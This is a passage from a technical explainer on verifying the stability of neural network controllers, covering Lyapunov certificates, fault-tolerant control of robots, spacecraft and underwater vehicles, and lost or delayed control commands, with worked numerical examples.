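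Changes in the environment are harder to guard against. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, argue that a fixed backup controller is unreliable for a walking robot because ice or sand can invalidate the model its proof relies on. Their backup uses the latest sensor data to update its model and recalculate its control law. It takes over at a boundary set inside the safety limits to allow for delays. They tested it in simulation. The update uses the robot's height, orientation and velocities without a direct measurement of friction, so the proof still assumes a bound on the model's error.

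Recalculation also adds a computation that can fail. In Cao and colleagues' similar system, solving for a new control law usually took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, and the solver fast enough to use on the robot gave less consistent solutions than a slower one. If the solver finds no solution in time, the decision module has no newly verified controller to switch to.

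## How can a computer check a stability proof for a neural controller?

The backup controller in a Simplex system is simple enough that an engineer can find a Lyapunov function for it by standard methods. A similar proof for the neural network would reduce the need for a backup, at least on the modelled plant. Lyapunov's conditions are the same for a network, but one with a few dozen ReLU units can apply a different linear law in each of far too many small regions to check by hand. A computer therefore has to find a Lyapunov function V and check that it meets the conditions over a stated region. The function and the check together are called a certificate.

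### Proposing and refuting candidates

Most methods alternate between two programs. A learner proposes a function V that meets the conditions at a finite set of sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again. If the verifier proves that none exists, this certifies V.

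For the loop with the matrix A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] from the earlier switching example, the learner chooses p in V = x₁² + px₂².

1. The only sample is (1, 0), where V falls from 1 to 0.25 whatever p is. The learner proposes p = 1.
2. The verifier finds (0, 1). The next state is (2, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 4.25. This sample rules out every p up to 5.33, so the learner proposes p = 6.
3. The verifier finds (1, 1), where V rises from 7 to 7.75. This rules out every p up to 7, and the learner proposes p = 8.
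4. No counterexample exists, and the search ends.

In this small case, algebra shows that V falls everywhere exactly when p is above 7.11. If the learner had proposed p = 7.05 in the third step, V would have fallen at all three samples but risen from 79.45 to 79.86 at (4, 3). Checking samples alone doesn't prove that V falls at the states between them, and denser sampling soon becomes impractical. A grid with 100 values for each of 12 state variables has 10²⁴ points.

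*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) proved that such a search can be guaranteed to finish. The paper uses quadratic functions V = xᵀPx, for which each counterexample rules out some of the possible matrices P. The learner picks its next candidate near the centre of the remaining set, so each counterexample removes a sizeable share of it. If the valid matrices fill a region of non-zero volume, the search finds one in a finite number of steps.

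This guarantee does not hold when V is itself a neural network, because the valid weights need not form a convex set. Dai and colleagues trained such functions on a growing set of counterexamples. Training took 8.4 seconds on average for a pendulum, but had not finished after five days for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They suspect that the network fitted the known counterexamples while creating violations elsewhere. They also tried adjusting the weights directly to reduce the worst violation in the region. This was slower for the pendulum, at 224 seconds, but it solved the quadrotor problem in an average of 65.7 hours over three runs.

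### The neighbourhood of the target

V and its rate of decrease both shrink to zero at the target, which leaves a verifier almost no margin there. For example, in the scalar loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) with V = x², a simple verifier might use only the bounds 0 < a ≤ x ≤ b. V is at least a² now and at most 0.25b² at the next step, so the verifier can prove a decrease if b < 2a. Twelve such intervals are enough to cover 0.001 to 4, but no finite number can reach zero. On an interval from 0 to b, the bounds allow V to rise by up to 0.25b², although V actually falls at every non-zero state.

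One remedy is to exclude a small ball around the target. The certificate then proves an ultimate bound, which means that trajectories reach the ball and afterwards stay within a level set of V that contains the ball and every state that can follow from it. To prove convergence to the target itself, an engineer can use the linear approximation at the target if it is accurate enough throughout the ball.

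A neural V can also fail to be positive near the target. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it is linear around a typical point. A linear function that is zero at the target is negative on one side of it. Dai and colleagues fix this by adding the term |Rx|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, where the matrix R is also learned. With one state variable, if the network contributes 0.3x, then V = 0.3x + r|x| is positive on both sides for any r above 0.3.

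The computer must check that V is lowest at the target (the positivity condition) as well as that V decreases as the system runs. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that doubles its state x at every step, with V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5. V falls at every step that starts with 0 < |x| ≤ 0.5. From x = 0.5, for instance, it drops from 2.81 to 1.80. But the system is unstable, and V falls only because it has a peak at the target, x = 0, and the state is moving away.

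### Solving formulas over the real numbers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. *Neural Lyapunov Control*, published in 2019 by Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao, used such a solver to check Lyapunov functions that were neural networks with one hidden layer. A solution to the formula is a counterexample, meaning a state outside the excluded ball where V is not positive or does not fall. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the conditions hold throughout the region. A reported solution may be spurious, because the solver allows a small numerical error.

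SMT solvers that work over the real numbers can handle sines, tanh units and other smooth functions without approximating them by straight lines. But the formula contains the plant, the controller and V nested inside one another, and quickly becomes too complicated to solve.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, extended the method to plants whose equations are unknown. They train one network to model the plant and then require V to fall at a rate greater than a margin β on that model. The margin has to cover the model's error. If every possible pair of state and command lies within a distance δ of a sample, that error is at most

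K_f δ + α + K_φ δ,

where α is the largest error at the samples, and K_f and K_φ limit how fast the plant and the model can change. For example, let K_f = K_φ = 5 and δ = α = 0.01, which gives an error of at most 0.11. If the slope of V never exceeds 2, a margin of 0.22 is enough.

This is a legitimate way to turn samples into a proof, but a less accurate model leaves a larger final error. Suppose the modelled loop is dx/dt = −x and V = x² on |x| ≤ 1. V falls at the rate 2x², which exceeds 0.22 only when |x| is above 0.33, so the excluded ball has to cover all points closer to the target. The designer must also know an upper limit for K_f, which no finite set of measurements can supply. Zhou and colleagues assume that this limit and the plant's linear approximation at the target are known.

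### Mixed-integer programming

Dai and colleagues encode every network as linear inequalities with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −2 and 3. Its output w then satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ z, w ≤ 3s and w ≤ z + 2(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

These constraints force w = z when s = 1 and w = 0 when s = 0. A standard solver can then maximise the violation of each Lyapunov condition over a box of states. If the maximum is zero, the condition holds. Otherwise, the solver returns the worst counterexample and others found during the search.

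For piecewise linear networks this encoding is exact. The plant must also be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues replaced its equations with a trained network. Every unit whose input can change sign needs its own 0–1 variable, and in the worst case the solver must try every combination. Thirty such units give about a billion combinations. Solvers usually rule out most of them early, but Dai and colleagues name scalability as the method's biggest challenge.

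### Bound propagation and splitting

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, avoid 0–1 variables by calculating bounds. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unit's output between two linear functions and passes these bounds on to the next layer. For example, if a ReLU unit's input z is between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. If the final bounds are too loose to prove the conditions, the verifier splits the box of states and repeats the check on the smaller boxes, where the bounds are usually tighter. This is the interval method above with tighter bounds, and graphics processors can work on many boxes at once. Yang and colleagues also adjusted the splitting rule to favour splits at the target.

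The method can use the plant's own nonlinear equations. The computation it needs grows with the number of boxes, which rises steeply with the number of state variables. With eight state variables, halving every side of a box produces 256 smaller boxes.

Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a chosen box and then took the largest level set inside the box as the certified region. In the clipped scalar loop, this fails for the box |x| ≤ 6, because V = x² rises beyond |x| = 5. The new condition is that every state in the box either

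- has V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- leads to a next state that is still in the box and has a sufficiently smaller V.

With ρ = 16, the same box passes, since the states beyond |x| = 4 are exempt.

The new condition also allows the certified region to reach the edges of the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional loop that shrinks every state by 10% per step. With V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box, the new method certifies the whole square, while the older one certifies only the largest circle inside it, or 79% of the area. In eight dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 1.6% of the box.

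During training, a gradient search that takes little compute looks for counterexamples, and the full verifier runs only afterwards. The search can miss violations, but this does not weaken the certificate, because the verifier still has to cover every state in the box.

### Replacing units with inequalities

Another approach describes each unit by inequalities and lets an optimiser search for V directly. In the clipped scalar loop, the command for |x| ≤ 4 always lies between −0.25x and −0.7x, which a single quadratic inequality expresses:

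(u + 0.25x)(u + 0.7x) ≤ 0.

The next state must then lie between 0.5x and 0.95x, so V = x² falls by at least 9.75% per step. For a linear plant and a network with many units, each unit contributes inequalities of this kind. A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can then search for a suitable P in V = xᵀPx without splitting the region.

The resulting proof covers every controller that satisfies the inequalities, not just the real one. Chen and colleagues cite work that uses this to include uncertainty about the plant. However, the program may find no V for a stable loop, because some other controller that satisfies the same inequalities would make the loop unstable.

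Semialgebraic methods reduce this loss by using polynomial equations as well. For a ReLU unit with input z and output y, the conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

have exactly one solution, y = max(0, z). The optimiser then looks for a V whose decrease it can write as a sum of squares plus terms that the conditions make non-negative. A sum of squares can never be negative, so the decrease is proved for all states at once.

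The tanh function satisfies no polynomial equation, so Detailleur and colleagues propose training networks with similarly shaped functions that satisfy one, such as cx/√(1 + c²x²). Networks that already use tanh still need an approximate description.

They tested the method on two plants with two state variables each. For a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping, they used it to prove global asymptotic stability. The other plant was unstable and had a limited actuator, which ruled out global stability. Its controller was a network with two hidden layers of five units that imitated a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. The certified region was smaller in volume than the set of states for which the original controller's optimisation problem had a solution, but it contained some states outside that set.

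The size of the optimisation problem limits this approach. The network in the second test had 12 units, including two that limit the output. Describing one step of the loop takes 30 variables, since the state, the units and the command each appear before and after the step. A general polynomial of degree six in 30 variables needs a matrix with 5,456 rows. Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the possible terms, which keeps the problem manageable but may miss a valid V. They report that earlier work with semialgebraic sets handled networks of up to several hundred units.

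Rounding is also a concern. The coefficients that Detailleur and colleagues print for the spring example include linear terms of about 10⁻⁷ that should be zero. Taken literally, these terms make V slightly negative within roughly 10⁻¹⁰ of the target. This has no practical effect on a mass and spring, but a strict proof would require removing them and rechecking the result in exact arithmetic.

### What the verifiers have certified

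| Loop | Dimensions | Study | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Dai and colleagues | up to 3 hours, with training |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Dai and colleagues | 1 day, with training |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Dai and colleagues | 3 days, with training |
| Pendulum | 2 | Yang and colleagues | 33 seconds, verification only |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | Yang and colleagues | 94 seconds, verification only |
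| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours, verification only |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | 8.9 hours, verification only |

Dai and colleagues' times include training, so the two sets of times are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison by running their verifier on networks that an earlier group had trained and checked by mixed-integer programming. The time fell from 448 to 129 seconds for a cart balancing a pole. It rose from 7.8 to 11.3 seconds for a simple pendulum, mostly because of start-up time.

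The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of progress. The 12-state quadrotor model was a neural approximation with a comparatively large error, whereas the 8-dimensional loop used the aircraft's equations of motion and a sensor that measures distances along six rays. Four of the loop's dimensions are errors in the controller's state estimate, because the proof must also show that the estimate converges.

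The certified regions are large for some of these machines. For the planar quadrotor, Dai and colleagues checked a box that includes tilts of up to 90 degrees in either direction, but certified only the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues limited the pendulum's motor to a third of the largest torque gravity exerts, which is enough to hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of vertical. Earlier studies allowed more than eight times gravity's largest torque, which makes the problem much easier.

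In the same comparison, Yang and colleagues found that the earlier group's check of a six-dimensional aircraft model had skipped parts of the region. The corrected program failed to certify the model. A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checked it. This is a good reason to publish V and the network, so that others can repeat the check with different software.

In 2024, verifiers could handle an eight-dimensional system in under nine hours, so they can do at least that much in 2026. Yang and colleagues call the sizes moderate and have not yet certified a control loop that uses camera images.

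### Why one neuron is already hard

Detailleur and colleagues cite a result showing that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even if its network has a single neuron. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can decide every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Making the network smaller does not guarantee an easy stability proof. With a linear plant and one ReLU unit, the closed loop has only two linear laws, one for each side of a boundary. The proof can still be hard because a trajectory with many state variables can cross the boundary in many ways.

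The result implies that every fast method will fail to determine whether some loops are stable. A semidefinite program of fixed degree will fail to verify some stable loops, and a method that keeps splitting the region may take impractically long. A particular loop may still be easy to check. One line of algebra was enough to prove the stability of the clipped scalar loop, which has two neurons.

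The theorem also treats the controller as given, whereas a designer can choose one that is easy to verify. Yang and colleagues do this by penalising large weights during training, which limits how sharply the network's output can change and tightens the bounds. In practice, this freedom probably matters more than the worst case.

### When the weights are part of the state

All these verifiers assume a fixed network. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari applied a computer-checked proof to a controller whose network keeps learning in flight, a type NASA used on the F-15. The method fixes the form of V but leaves a few coefficients open. The program QEPCAD then determines whether any values of the coefficients satisfy the Lyapunov-type conditions for every state.

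The gains are diagonal, so roll, pitch and yaw can be treated separately. For one axis, let e be the error in the rate of rotation and q its integral over time. Then

de/dt = −K_p e − K_i q + w and dq/dt = e,

where w is the difference between the network's output and the effect of the damage that it should cancel. Tiwari chose the form V = e² + bq², for which

dV/dt = −2K_p e² + 2(b − K_i)eq + 2ew.

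QEPCAD returned b = 10 and proved that if |w| never exceeds 1, the error always returns to |e| ≤ 1, regardless of the initial weights and the type of damage. A second proof dropped the limit on w and showed that e² comes down to 0.05w² in the limit. A stronger version, requiring the error to get there in finite time, failed because V can fall arbitrarily slowly.

One advantage of a certificate is that anyone can check it. Choosing b = K_i removes the middle term of dV/dt, and the rest is below −1 whenever |w| ≤ 1, |e| > 1 and K_p is at least 1.5. The gains listed in the paper satisfy this, so the first result holds. But the listed K_i is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw, so with the published b = 10 the middle term is not zero on any axis and can outweigh the others when q is large. The constant in the second result is 1/K_p², which is 0.04 for roll but 0.08 for pitch and 0.125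 for yaw. The method still works, but the published certificate does not match the published controller. The published values of 10 and 0.05 would fit K_p = 5 and K_i = 10, so Tiwari may have run the program with different gains.

The property that the error "always returns" to the range |e| ≤ 1 is weaker than an ultimate bound, because it allows the error to leave the range repeatedly as long as it comes back each time.

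These two proofs treat w as an outside disturbance and ignore how the network learns. A third analysis includes the learning law but assumes that the damage and the network's features β stay constant. The weights then enter only through w, which changes at the rate

dw/dt = −g[q/K_i + e(1 + 1/K_i)/K_p],

where g is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of β. The loop is now linear with three state variables, and a standard stability test reduces to

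K_p K_i + g > 0.

This is true for every positive g, and QEPCAD likewise proved stability for all values of β. The learning rate therefore has no upper limit in this model, but the model contains no delay, and even a short one would impose a limit, as in the constant-force example. Tiwari calls constant features a strong assumption. The features depend on the aircraft's motion and commands, so they change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres, and stability for each fixed β does not imply stability when β varies.

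Tiwari also studied controllers that use least squares to learn a model of the damaged aircraft, and found a case where the estimated parameters never converge to the true ones. If every measured state is perpendicular to the vector of unknown parameters, the output is always zero. An initial estimate of zero already fits these data, so it never changes. With random variation of 0.1% in the measurements, the error was still 10% after 10,000 updates. This problem affected the flight model, whose data were almost perpendicular to the parameter vector. Multiplying the data by a large factor, which gives them more weight relative to the initial estimate, improved convergence.

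Size limits this approach even more than the others. According to Tiwari, automated tools can fail on models with as few as five variables, and QEPCAD is unreliable in practice. The proofs were feasible because each axis needed only two or three variables.

### The model and the region

Each certificate here applies only to a particular set of equations within a particular region. When Dai and colleagues simulated the 12-state quadrotor with its original equations instead of the neural approximation, V sometimes rose, which the certificate rules out only for the approximation. The quadrotor still reached its target in every case, but the certificate did not guarantee that it would.

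For the planar quadrotor, the neural approximation was about a hundred times more accurate in mean squared error. Dai and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with the original equations, from starting states in a box slightly larger than the verified one. The neural controller succeeded in 9,996 of them, and a standard linear controller in 8,078. These samples are good evidence that the neural controller works beyond what its certificate covers, but they don't prove it.

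A margin like the one Zhou and colleagues use can extend a certificate to every plant within a known distance of the model. Yang and colleagues include no such margin and allow for uncertainty only in the starting state and the initial estimate. A jammed actuator or a late measurement changes how each state leads to the next, so a certificate covers such a fault only if the designer included the fault in the equations before the check.

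## Does the proof survive a damaged actuator, sensor or airframe?

Engineers can extend a stability proof to physical faults by certifying one fixed controller against a list of faults, or by letting the controller adapt after a fault and proving that the error stays bounded. Either way, they first need a model of how the fault affects the closed loop.

### Writing faults into the equations

A common model of actuator damage multiplies every command by an effectiveness λ between 0 and 1. The clipped scalar loop becomes

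x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + λu(k).

Near the target, where u = −0.7x, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7λ, where λ is the fraction of the actuator's effect that remains. This factor is below 1 if λ is above about 0.29, so the target stays stable even if the actuator loses 70% of its effect. Further away, the actuator can deliver at most λ, so the state returns only if it starts within |x| < 5λ. At λ = 0.5, this region of attraction halves to |x| < 2.5. At λ = 0.3, it shrinks to |x| < 1.5, and a small deviation takes about 230 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size.

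Other faults change other parts of the equation.

| Fault in the scalar loop | Next state near the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5x | returns from \|x\| < 5 |
| Actuator delivers half of each command | 0.85x | returns from \|x\| < 2.5 |
| Sensor shows half the true value | 0.85x | returns from \|x\| < 5 |
| Sensor reads 0.5 too high | 0.5x − 0.35 | settles at −0.7 from \|x\| < 5 |
| Altered aerodynamics raise the growth factor to 1.4 | 0.7x | returns from \|x\| < 2.5 |
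| Actuator sticks at 0.2 | 1.2x + 0.2 | diverges, except from x = −1 |
| Half effectiveness and a growth factor of 1.4 | 1.05x | diverges from every non-zero state |

The weak actuator and the faulty sensor give the same factor near the target, so a linear test there cannot distinguish them. With the faulty sensor, however, the actuator can still deliver its full force at large deviations, and the region of attraction does not shrink. The sensor with a constant bias leaves the loop stable around the wrong state, and the sensor reads −0.2 when the true value is −0.7.

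The last row combines two faults that the loop survives separately. The original controller fails here because its gain is too low for the damaged plant. The actuator is still strong enough to hold the plant, since a higher-gain controller, u = −1.8x clipped as before, brings back every state with |x| < 1.25.

### One controller for a list of faults

Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed controller for the healthy plant and every listed fault, so it needs no fault diagnosis. The proof uses a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases in all these cases. In the scalar loop, V = x² decreases for every λ from 0.5 to 1 whenever 0 < |x| < 2.5. Because V is the same in every case, the proof still holds if the fault comes and goes, as with switching between controllers.

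Tolerating severe faults makes the healthy loop perform worse. If the controller uses a gain g instead of 0.7, the healthy loop is stable only if g is below 2.2, and the damaged loop only if λg is above 0.2. A single gain can cover every effectiveness λ from 1 down to 0.1 only if it lies between 2 and 2.2. At g = 2.1, the healthy loop overshoots the target at every step and removes only 10% of a small deviation each time, compared with 50% with a gain of 0.7.

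*Passive Fault-Tolerant Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control* (Grande, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to simulated underwater vehicles. Some of these vehicles work for months on little power, so adding sensors to monitor the actuators is undesirable. The method trains one network as the controller and another as V. It uses the same kind of counterexample search as *Neural Lyapunov Control*, but requires V to decrease under every listed fault as well as under the healthy equations.

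In the first test, a vehicle with three thrusters had to hold a speed of 0.5 metres per second without turning. The model had two state variables, forward speed and turning rate. When only one particular thruster could fail completely, all ten training runs on an office laptop produced a certified controller, taking 3 seconds on average. When any one of the three could fail, nine of ten runs succeeded, taking 10 seconds on average and at most 39.

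No fixed controller can hold exactly 0.5 metres per second in all of these cases. For the vehicle to stay at the target speed after losing a thruster, that thruster must already produce no force there. If this is true of all three thrusters, there is no force to overcome drag. The certificate therefore has to exclude a small ball around the target, regardless of the solver. In simulations of controllers certified for the loss of either of two thrusters, the vehicle ran slightly above the target speed before any fault. Its speed dropped when a thruster failed at 50 seconds, but stayed within 0.01 metres per second of the target.

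The second test used an underwater glider, which climbs and dives by changing its buoyancy. One of its two stern planes jammed at a fixed angle. The software found a certified controller in 103 seconds, and in simulation the glider's speed stayed within the chosen limits after the jam. In the model, the buoyancy device acts instantly, but it normally takes 30 seconds or more, and the certificate does not cover the effect of this delay.

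As explained earlier, this kind of certificate guarantees only that trajectories stay near the excluded ball after reaching it. Grande and colleagues state that trajectories never leave the ball, but with the V published for the glider, the state can reach about 1.6 times the ball's radius.

Grande and colleagues also compared their method with H∞ control, an established design method that limits how strongly outside inputs can affect the error. The H∞ software found no controller within a real thruster's 37.1-newton limit, and first succeeded when they raised the limit to 880 newtons. The neural controller stayed within the original limit and had a similar steady error, but responded more slowly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to H∞ control, which also had to meet a 10-second response-time target.

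### Combined and unlisted faults

The certificates for the underwater vehicles assume at most one fault at a time. Grande and colleagues argue that control alone often cannot save a vehicle with several simultaneous faults, and that operators should abort the mission and recover the vehicle.

For the three-thruster vehicle, the proof also covers some faults outside this assumption. The effectiveness of each thruster enters dV/dt linearly, so if V falls with all thrusters healthy and with any one of them dead, it must also fall for every weighted average of these cases. These averages include two thrusters that each lose half their force and three that each lose a third, but not two dead thrusters.

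The same argument applies to the third test, which allowed one thruster to lose anything from 0 to 100% of its force. The solver searched over all these values as well as all states, but for this model, checking only the two extremes of force loss would have been enough.

This guarantee does not extend to other kinds of fault. A bent thruster may push in a new direction, and a biased speed sensor changes the input to the controller. Neither is a mixture of healthy and dead thrusters. A designer can add such faults to the list, but the same controller and the same V must then satisfy another condition for each one. Grande and colleagues had to use a larger control network to find certificates reliably when any of the three thrusters could fail. They leave noisy measurements, disturbances and models with more state variables to future work.

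### Adapting after the fault

An adaptive controller does not need a separate proof for each severity of damage, but it must adapt before the plant becomes unrecoverable. If λ in the scalar loop suddenly drops to 0.25, no controller can recover a state beyond |x| = 1.25, so adaptation cannot help if the drop occurs at x = 1.3. After the drop, small deviations grow by 2.5% per step under the original controller. Starting from x = 1, the state passes the limit at the tenth step, so the controller has at most nine steps to raise its gain above 0.8.

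An ultimate bound describes the error after this transient, but the Lyapunov function also limits the transient itself. In the earlier continuous-time example with one weight and no disturbance, suppose the loop is at rest with the correct weight when a fault changes the true weight by ΔW. V jumps to ΔW²/(2γ), so the deviation can never exceed |ΔW|/√γ. Faster learning reduces this limit but also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate.

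Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, adapt only one layer of a network to save computation. They first train the network on simulated faults to add corrections to an ordinary controller. To choose the layer, they make small random changes to each layer's weights in simulation and measure the average change in tracking error. They select the layer with the lowest average, since a negative average means the changes reduced the error.

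This score can miss a useful layer. If the error is 1 + 2w and the weight w is currently zero, random changes of +0.1 and −0.1 to w give errors of 1.2 and 0.8. The average change in error is zero, even though lowering w would reduce the error. Because the random changes are equally likely in both directions, the score mainly measures the error's curvature, not how much a deliberate update could reduce the error.

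During operation, backpropagation updates the selected layer, and sigma-modification damps its weights. The theorem gives an ultimate bound on the tracking and weight errors if every actuator keeps some effectiveness. It also assumes a fixed limit on the remainder term that an adjustable inner layer adds, so the proof still needs a separate argument that the weights stay in the region where this limit holds.

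The test simulated a spacecraft that turns using four reaction wheels. One wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness from 10 to 25 seconds, and another lost 75% from 20 to 50 seconds. Adapting the fourth of the network's six layers gave a smaller error than adapting the first, the fifth or none. The published comparison leaves out the last layer, which earlier methods usually adapt, so it does not show that the new selection method improves on them.

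Taheri and colleagues also tried giving the ordinary controller an estimate of the damage. Tracking improved with an estimated loss of 40% for the first wheel, where the true loss was 50%, but worsened with an estimate of 45% for the second wheel, where the true loss was 75%. The estimates still meet the theorem's condition for a smaller error bound, because the largest error in the estimate divided by the smallest estimated effectiveness is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, which is less than the largest loss of 0.75. Meeting the condition lowers only the upper bound on the tracking error, so the error itself can still increase.

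A false diagnosis can even destabilise a healthy plant. Suppose the actuator in the scalar loop is undamaged, but its effectiveness is estimated at 0.25. If the controller divides its gain by that estimate, the gain becomes 2.8, and each step multiplies a small deviation by −1.6.

In *Geometric Fault-Tolerant Neural Network Tracking Control of Unknown Systems*, Chhabra and Abdollahi (2025) developed an adaptive controller for vehicles that both move and rotate. They represent position and orientation with matrices from a Lie group, a smooth set of motions that can be combined and reversed, because roll, pitch and yaw angles can't describe some orientations uniquely. The vehicle's dynamics may be unknown, but the vehicle must have an independent input for every direction of motion and rotation, and each actuator must remain at least partly effective.

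The network supplies the entire command. It adapts its output weights to improve tracking and its inner weights to reduce control effort. The theorem gives ultimate bounds for the weights and the tracking error if the initial position and orientation error is small enough and the gains meet certain conditions. The theorem may therefore not apply after damage that throws the vehicle far off its path.

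The bound on the output weights is also very loose. It always exceeds the assumed limit on the size of the ideal weights, so even a network whose output weights are all zero satisfies it. The tracking part of the proof uses no other property of the learned output weights, so it would apply equally to a controller that never issued a command. This makes it weak evidence that learning keeps the vehicle on course. Chhabra and Abdollahi tested the controller only in simulation, on vehicles that had to keep a formation.

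### Staying close to a trusted loop

A damaged control loop can be stable and still perform badly. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far a loop with a neural controller can deviate from a reference loop that has a trusted controller and starts in the same state.

Let y and ŷ be the outputs of the neural and reference loops, and let π and π* be their controllers. The difference between the commands is

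π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket is the gap y − ŷ multiplied by slopes of the network, which lie within a known range. The second is the network's training error. The method describes this error and the plant's uncertainty by inequalities called integral quadratic constraints, which limit a component's output relative to its input over time. A Lyapunov function for the gap then gives a number γ such that

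‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where ‖y‖² is the integral of y² over time. If γ is below 1, the gap is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times ‖ŷ‖.

The scalar loop shows what such a bound adds to a stability proof. The healthy loop serves as the reference, and both it and the damaged loop receive the same outside signal r. While the commands stay within the actuator limit, the gap between the two outputs is at most 16% of the reference output at λ = 0.9 and at most 233% at λ = 0.5. A constant signal of 0.15 produces the full 233% gap, with the healthy loop settling at 0.3 and the damaged one at 1. The damaged loop is stable in both cases, but at λ = 0.5 it no longer follows the reference in any useful sense.

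For a one-joint robot arm, Zenati and colleagues obtained γ = 0.057, which limits the gap to 12.0% of the reference output. In two simulated runs, the ratio that γ bounds peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051. However, the published equations for the gap use the reference loop's damping coefficient of 6, while the arm's is 2. The bound may therefore not apply to the arm the paper describes.

The paper's other example was a Mars lander. Its limits were 10% to 20% of the reference output for the three position coordinates and 1% to 2.5% for the velocities. Both tests were simulations, although the paper's conclusion refers to "real-world experiments", and neither included a fault. The uncertainty came from nonlinear terms that the linear reference model leaves out. For the lander this was air drag, which never exceeded 2% of the maximum thrust. To cover a damaged actuator, an engineer would have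 to add another inequality, for example that the actuator delivers between 90% and 100% of each command.

The lander's output stayed within the expected range even in a run that the paper labels a failed landing. However, the bound limits the gap over the whole run, not at each moment. If the reference output is 1 for 100 seconds, a limit of 12% still allows a gap of 1.2 for one second, which could be the second of touchdown. Zenati and colleagues derived a separate limit on the largest momentary gap, but their software could not calculate it.

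### When too little control remains

Spare actuators help only if the remaining ones can overcome the fault. Suppose two actuators share the work in the scalar loop, each with a limit of 0.5 and a command of −0.35x. If one jams at 0.3, the other is strong enough to cancel this force at the target, but its control law does not make it do so, and the state diverges from every starting point except −4.

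If the jam is detected, the controller can add a constant command of −0.3. This makes the target an equilibrium again but leaves only 0.2 of force for pushing the state down. The loop then recovers from states between −4 and 1. If the first actuator jams at 0.5 instead, the second can at most cancel it, and no controller can return a positive state to the target.

The simulated spacecraft stayed well within this kind of limit. Following its path took only about 0.02 newton-metres of torque in roll or pitch, not counting the torque needed to counter disturbances. Each wheel could deliver 0.14 newton-metres when healthy, and a 75% loss still left 0.035. The simulation tested whether the controller could adjust to weaker wheels, but not whether it could cope with barely enough torque for the manoeuvre.

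## Does the proof survive lost, late or falsified data?

Strong actuators are of little use if their commands arrive late, never arrive or are based on false readings. A stability proof can account for these faults only if there is a limit on how long communication can fail or how far the data can be from the truth.

### Missing commands

Suppose that the actuator in the scalar loop applies zero whenever a command fails to arrive, and ignore the actuator's limit for the moment. A step with a command halves the state, so V = x² falls to 0.25 of its value. A step without one lets the state grow by 20%, and V rises to 1.44 times its value. If a fraction p of the commands goes missing in the long run, V tends to zero provided that

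0.25^(1 − p) × 1.44^p < 1,

which means p below about 0.79. This is a switched Lyapunov argument. V no longer falls at every step, but its falls outweigh its rises.

A long-run average does not limit the length of a single outage. Nine losses in a row move the state from x = 1 to x = 5.16. With the actuator limit restored, that state is outside the region of attraction, and no later command can bring it back.

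Random losses cause a similar problem. If a radio link drops each command independently with probability p, the expected value of V falls only when 0.25(1 − p) + 1.44p < 1, or p < 0.63. When p is between 0.63 and 0.79, almost every trajectory of the unlimited loop converges, but rare long outages make the expected value of V grow.

A useful condition therefore has to limit bursts as well as the average loss rate. One such condition allows at most κ + n/T losses in any n consecutive steps, where 1/T is the long-run loss rate and κ allows for bursts. With T = 2 and κ = 4, no outage can last more than eight steps, and an eight-step outage increases x from 1 to 4.30.

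Even this is not enough for the loop with a limited actuator, because the condition still allows every second command to be lost after the eight losses. From 4.30, the full command lowers the state only to 4.16, and the next loss raises it to 4.99. Another command and another loss bring it to 5.99. The argument for the unlimited loop is safe to use only if |x| starts at or below 0.33, which keeps the state in the range where the limit has no effect.

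### How much denial of service a loop can tolerate

A denial-of-service attack blocks messages, for example by jamming a radio link. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) proved that a linear plant with a sampled controller stays exponentially stable if outages take up a small enough share of time. They did not assume that outages were random, because an attacker has no reason to follow a probability distribution.

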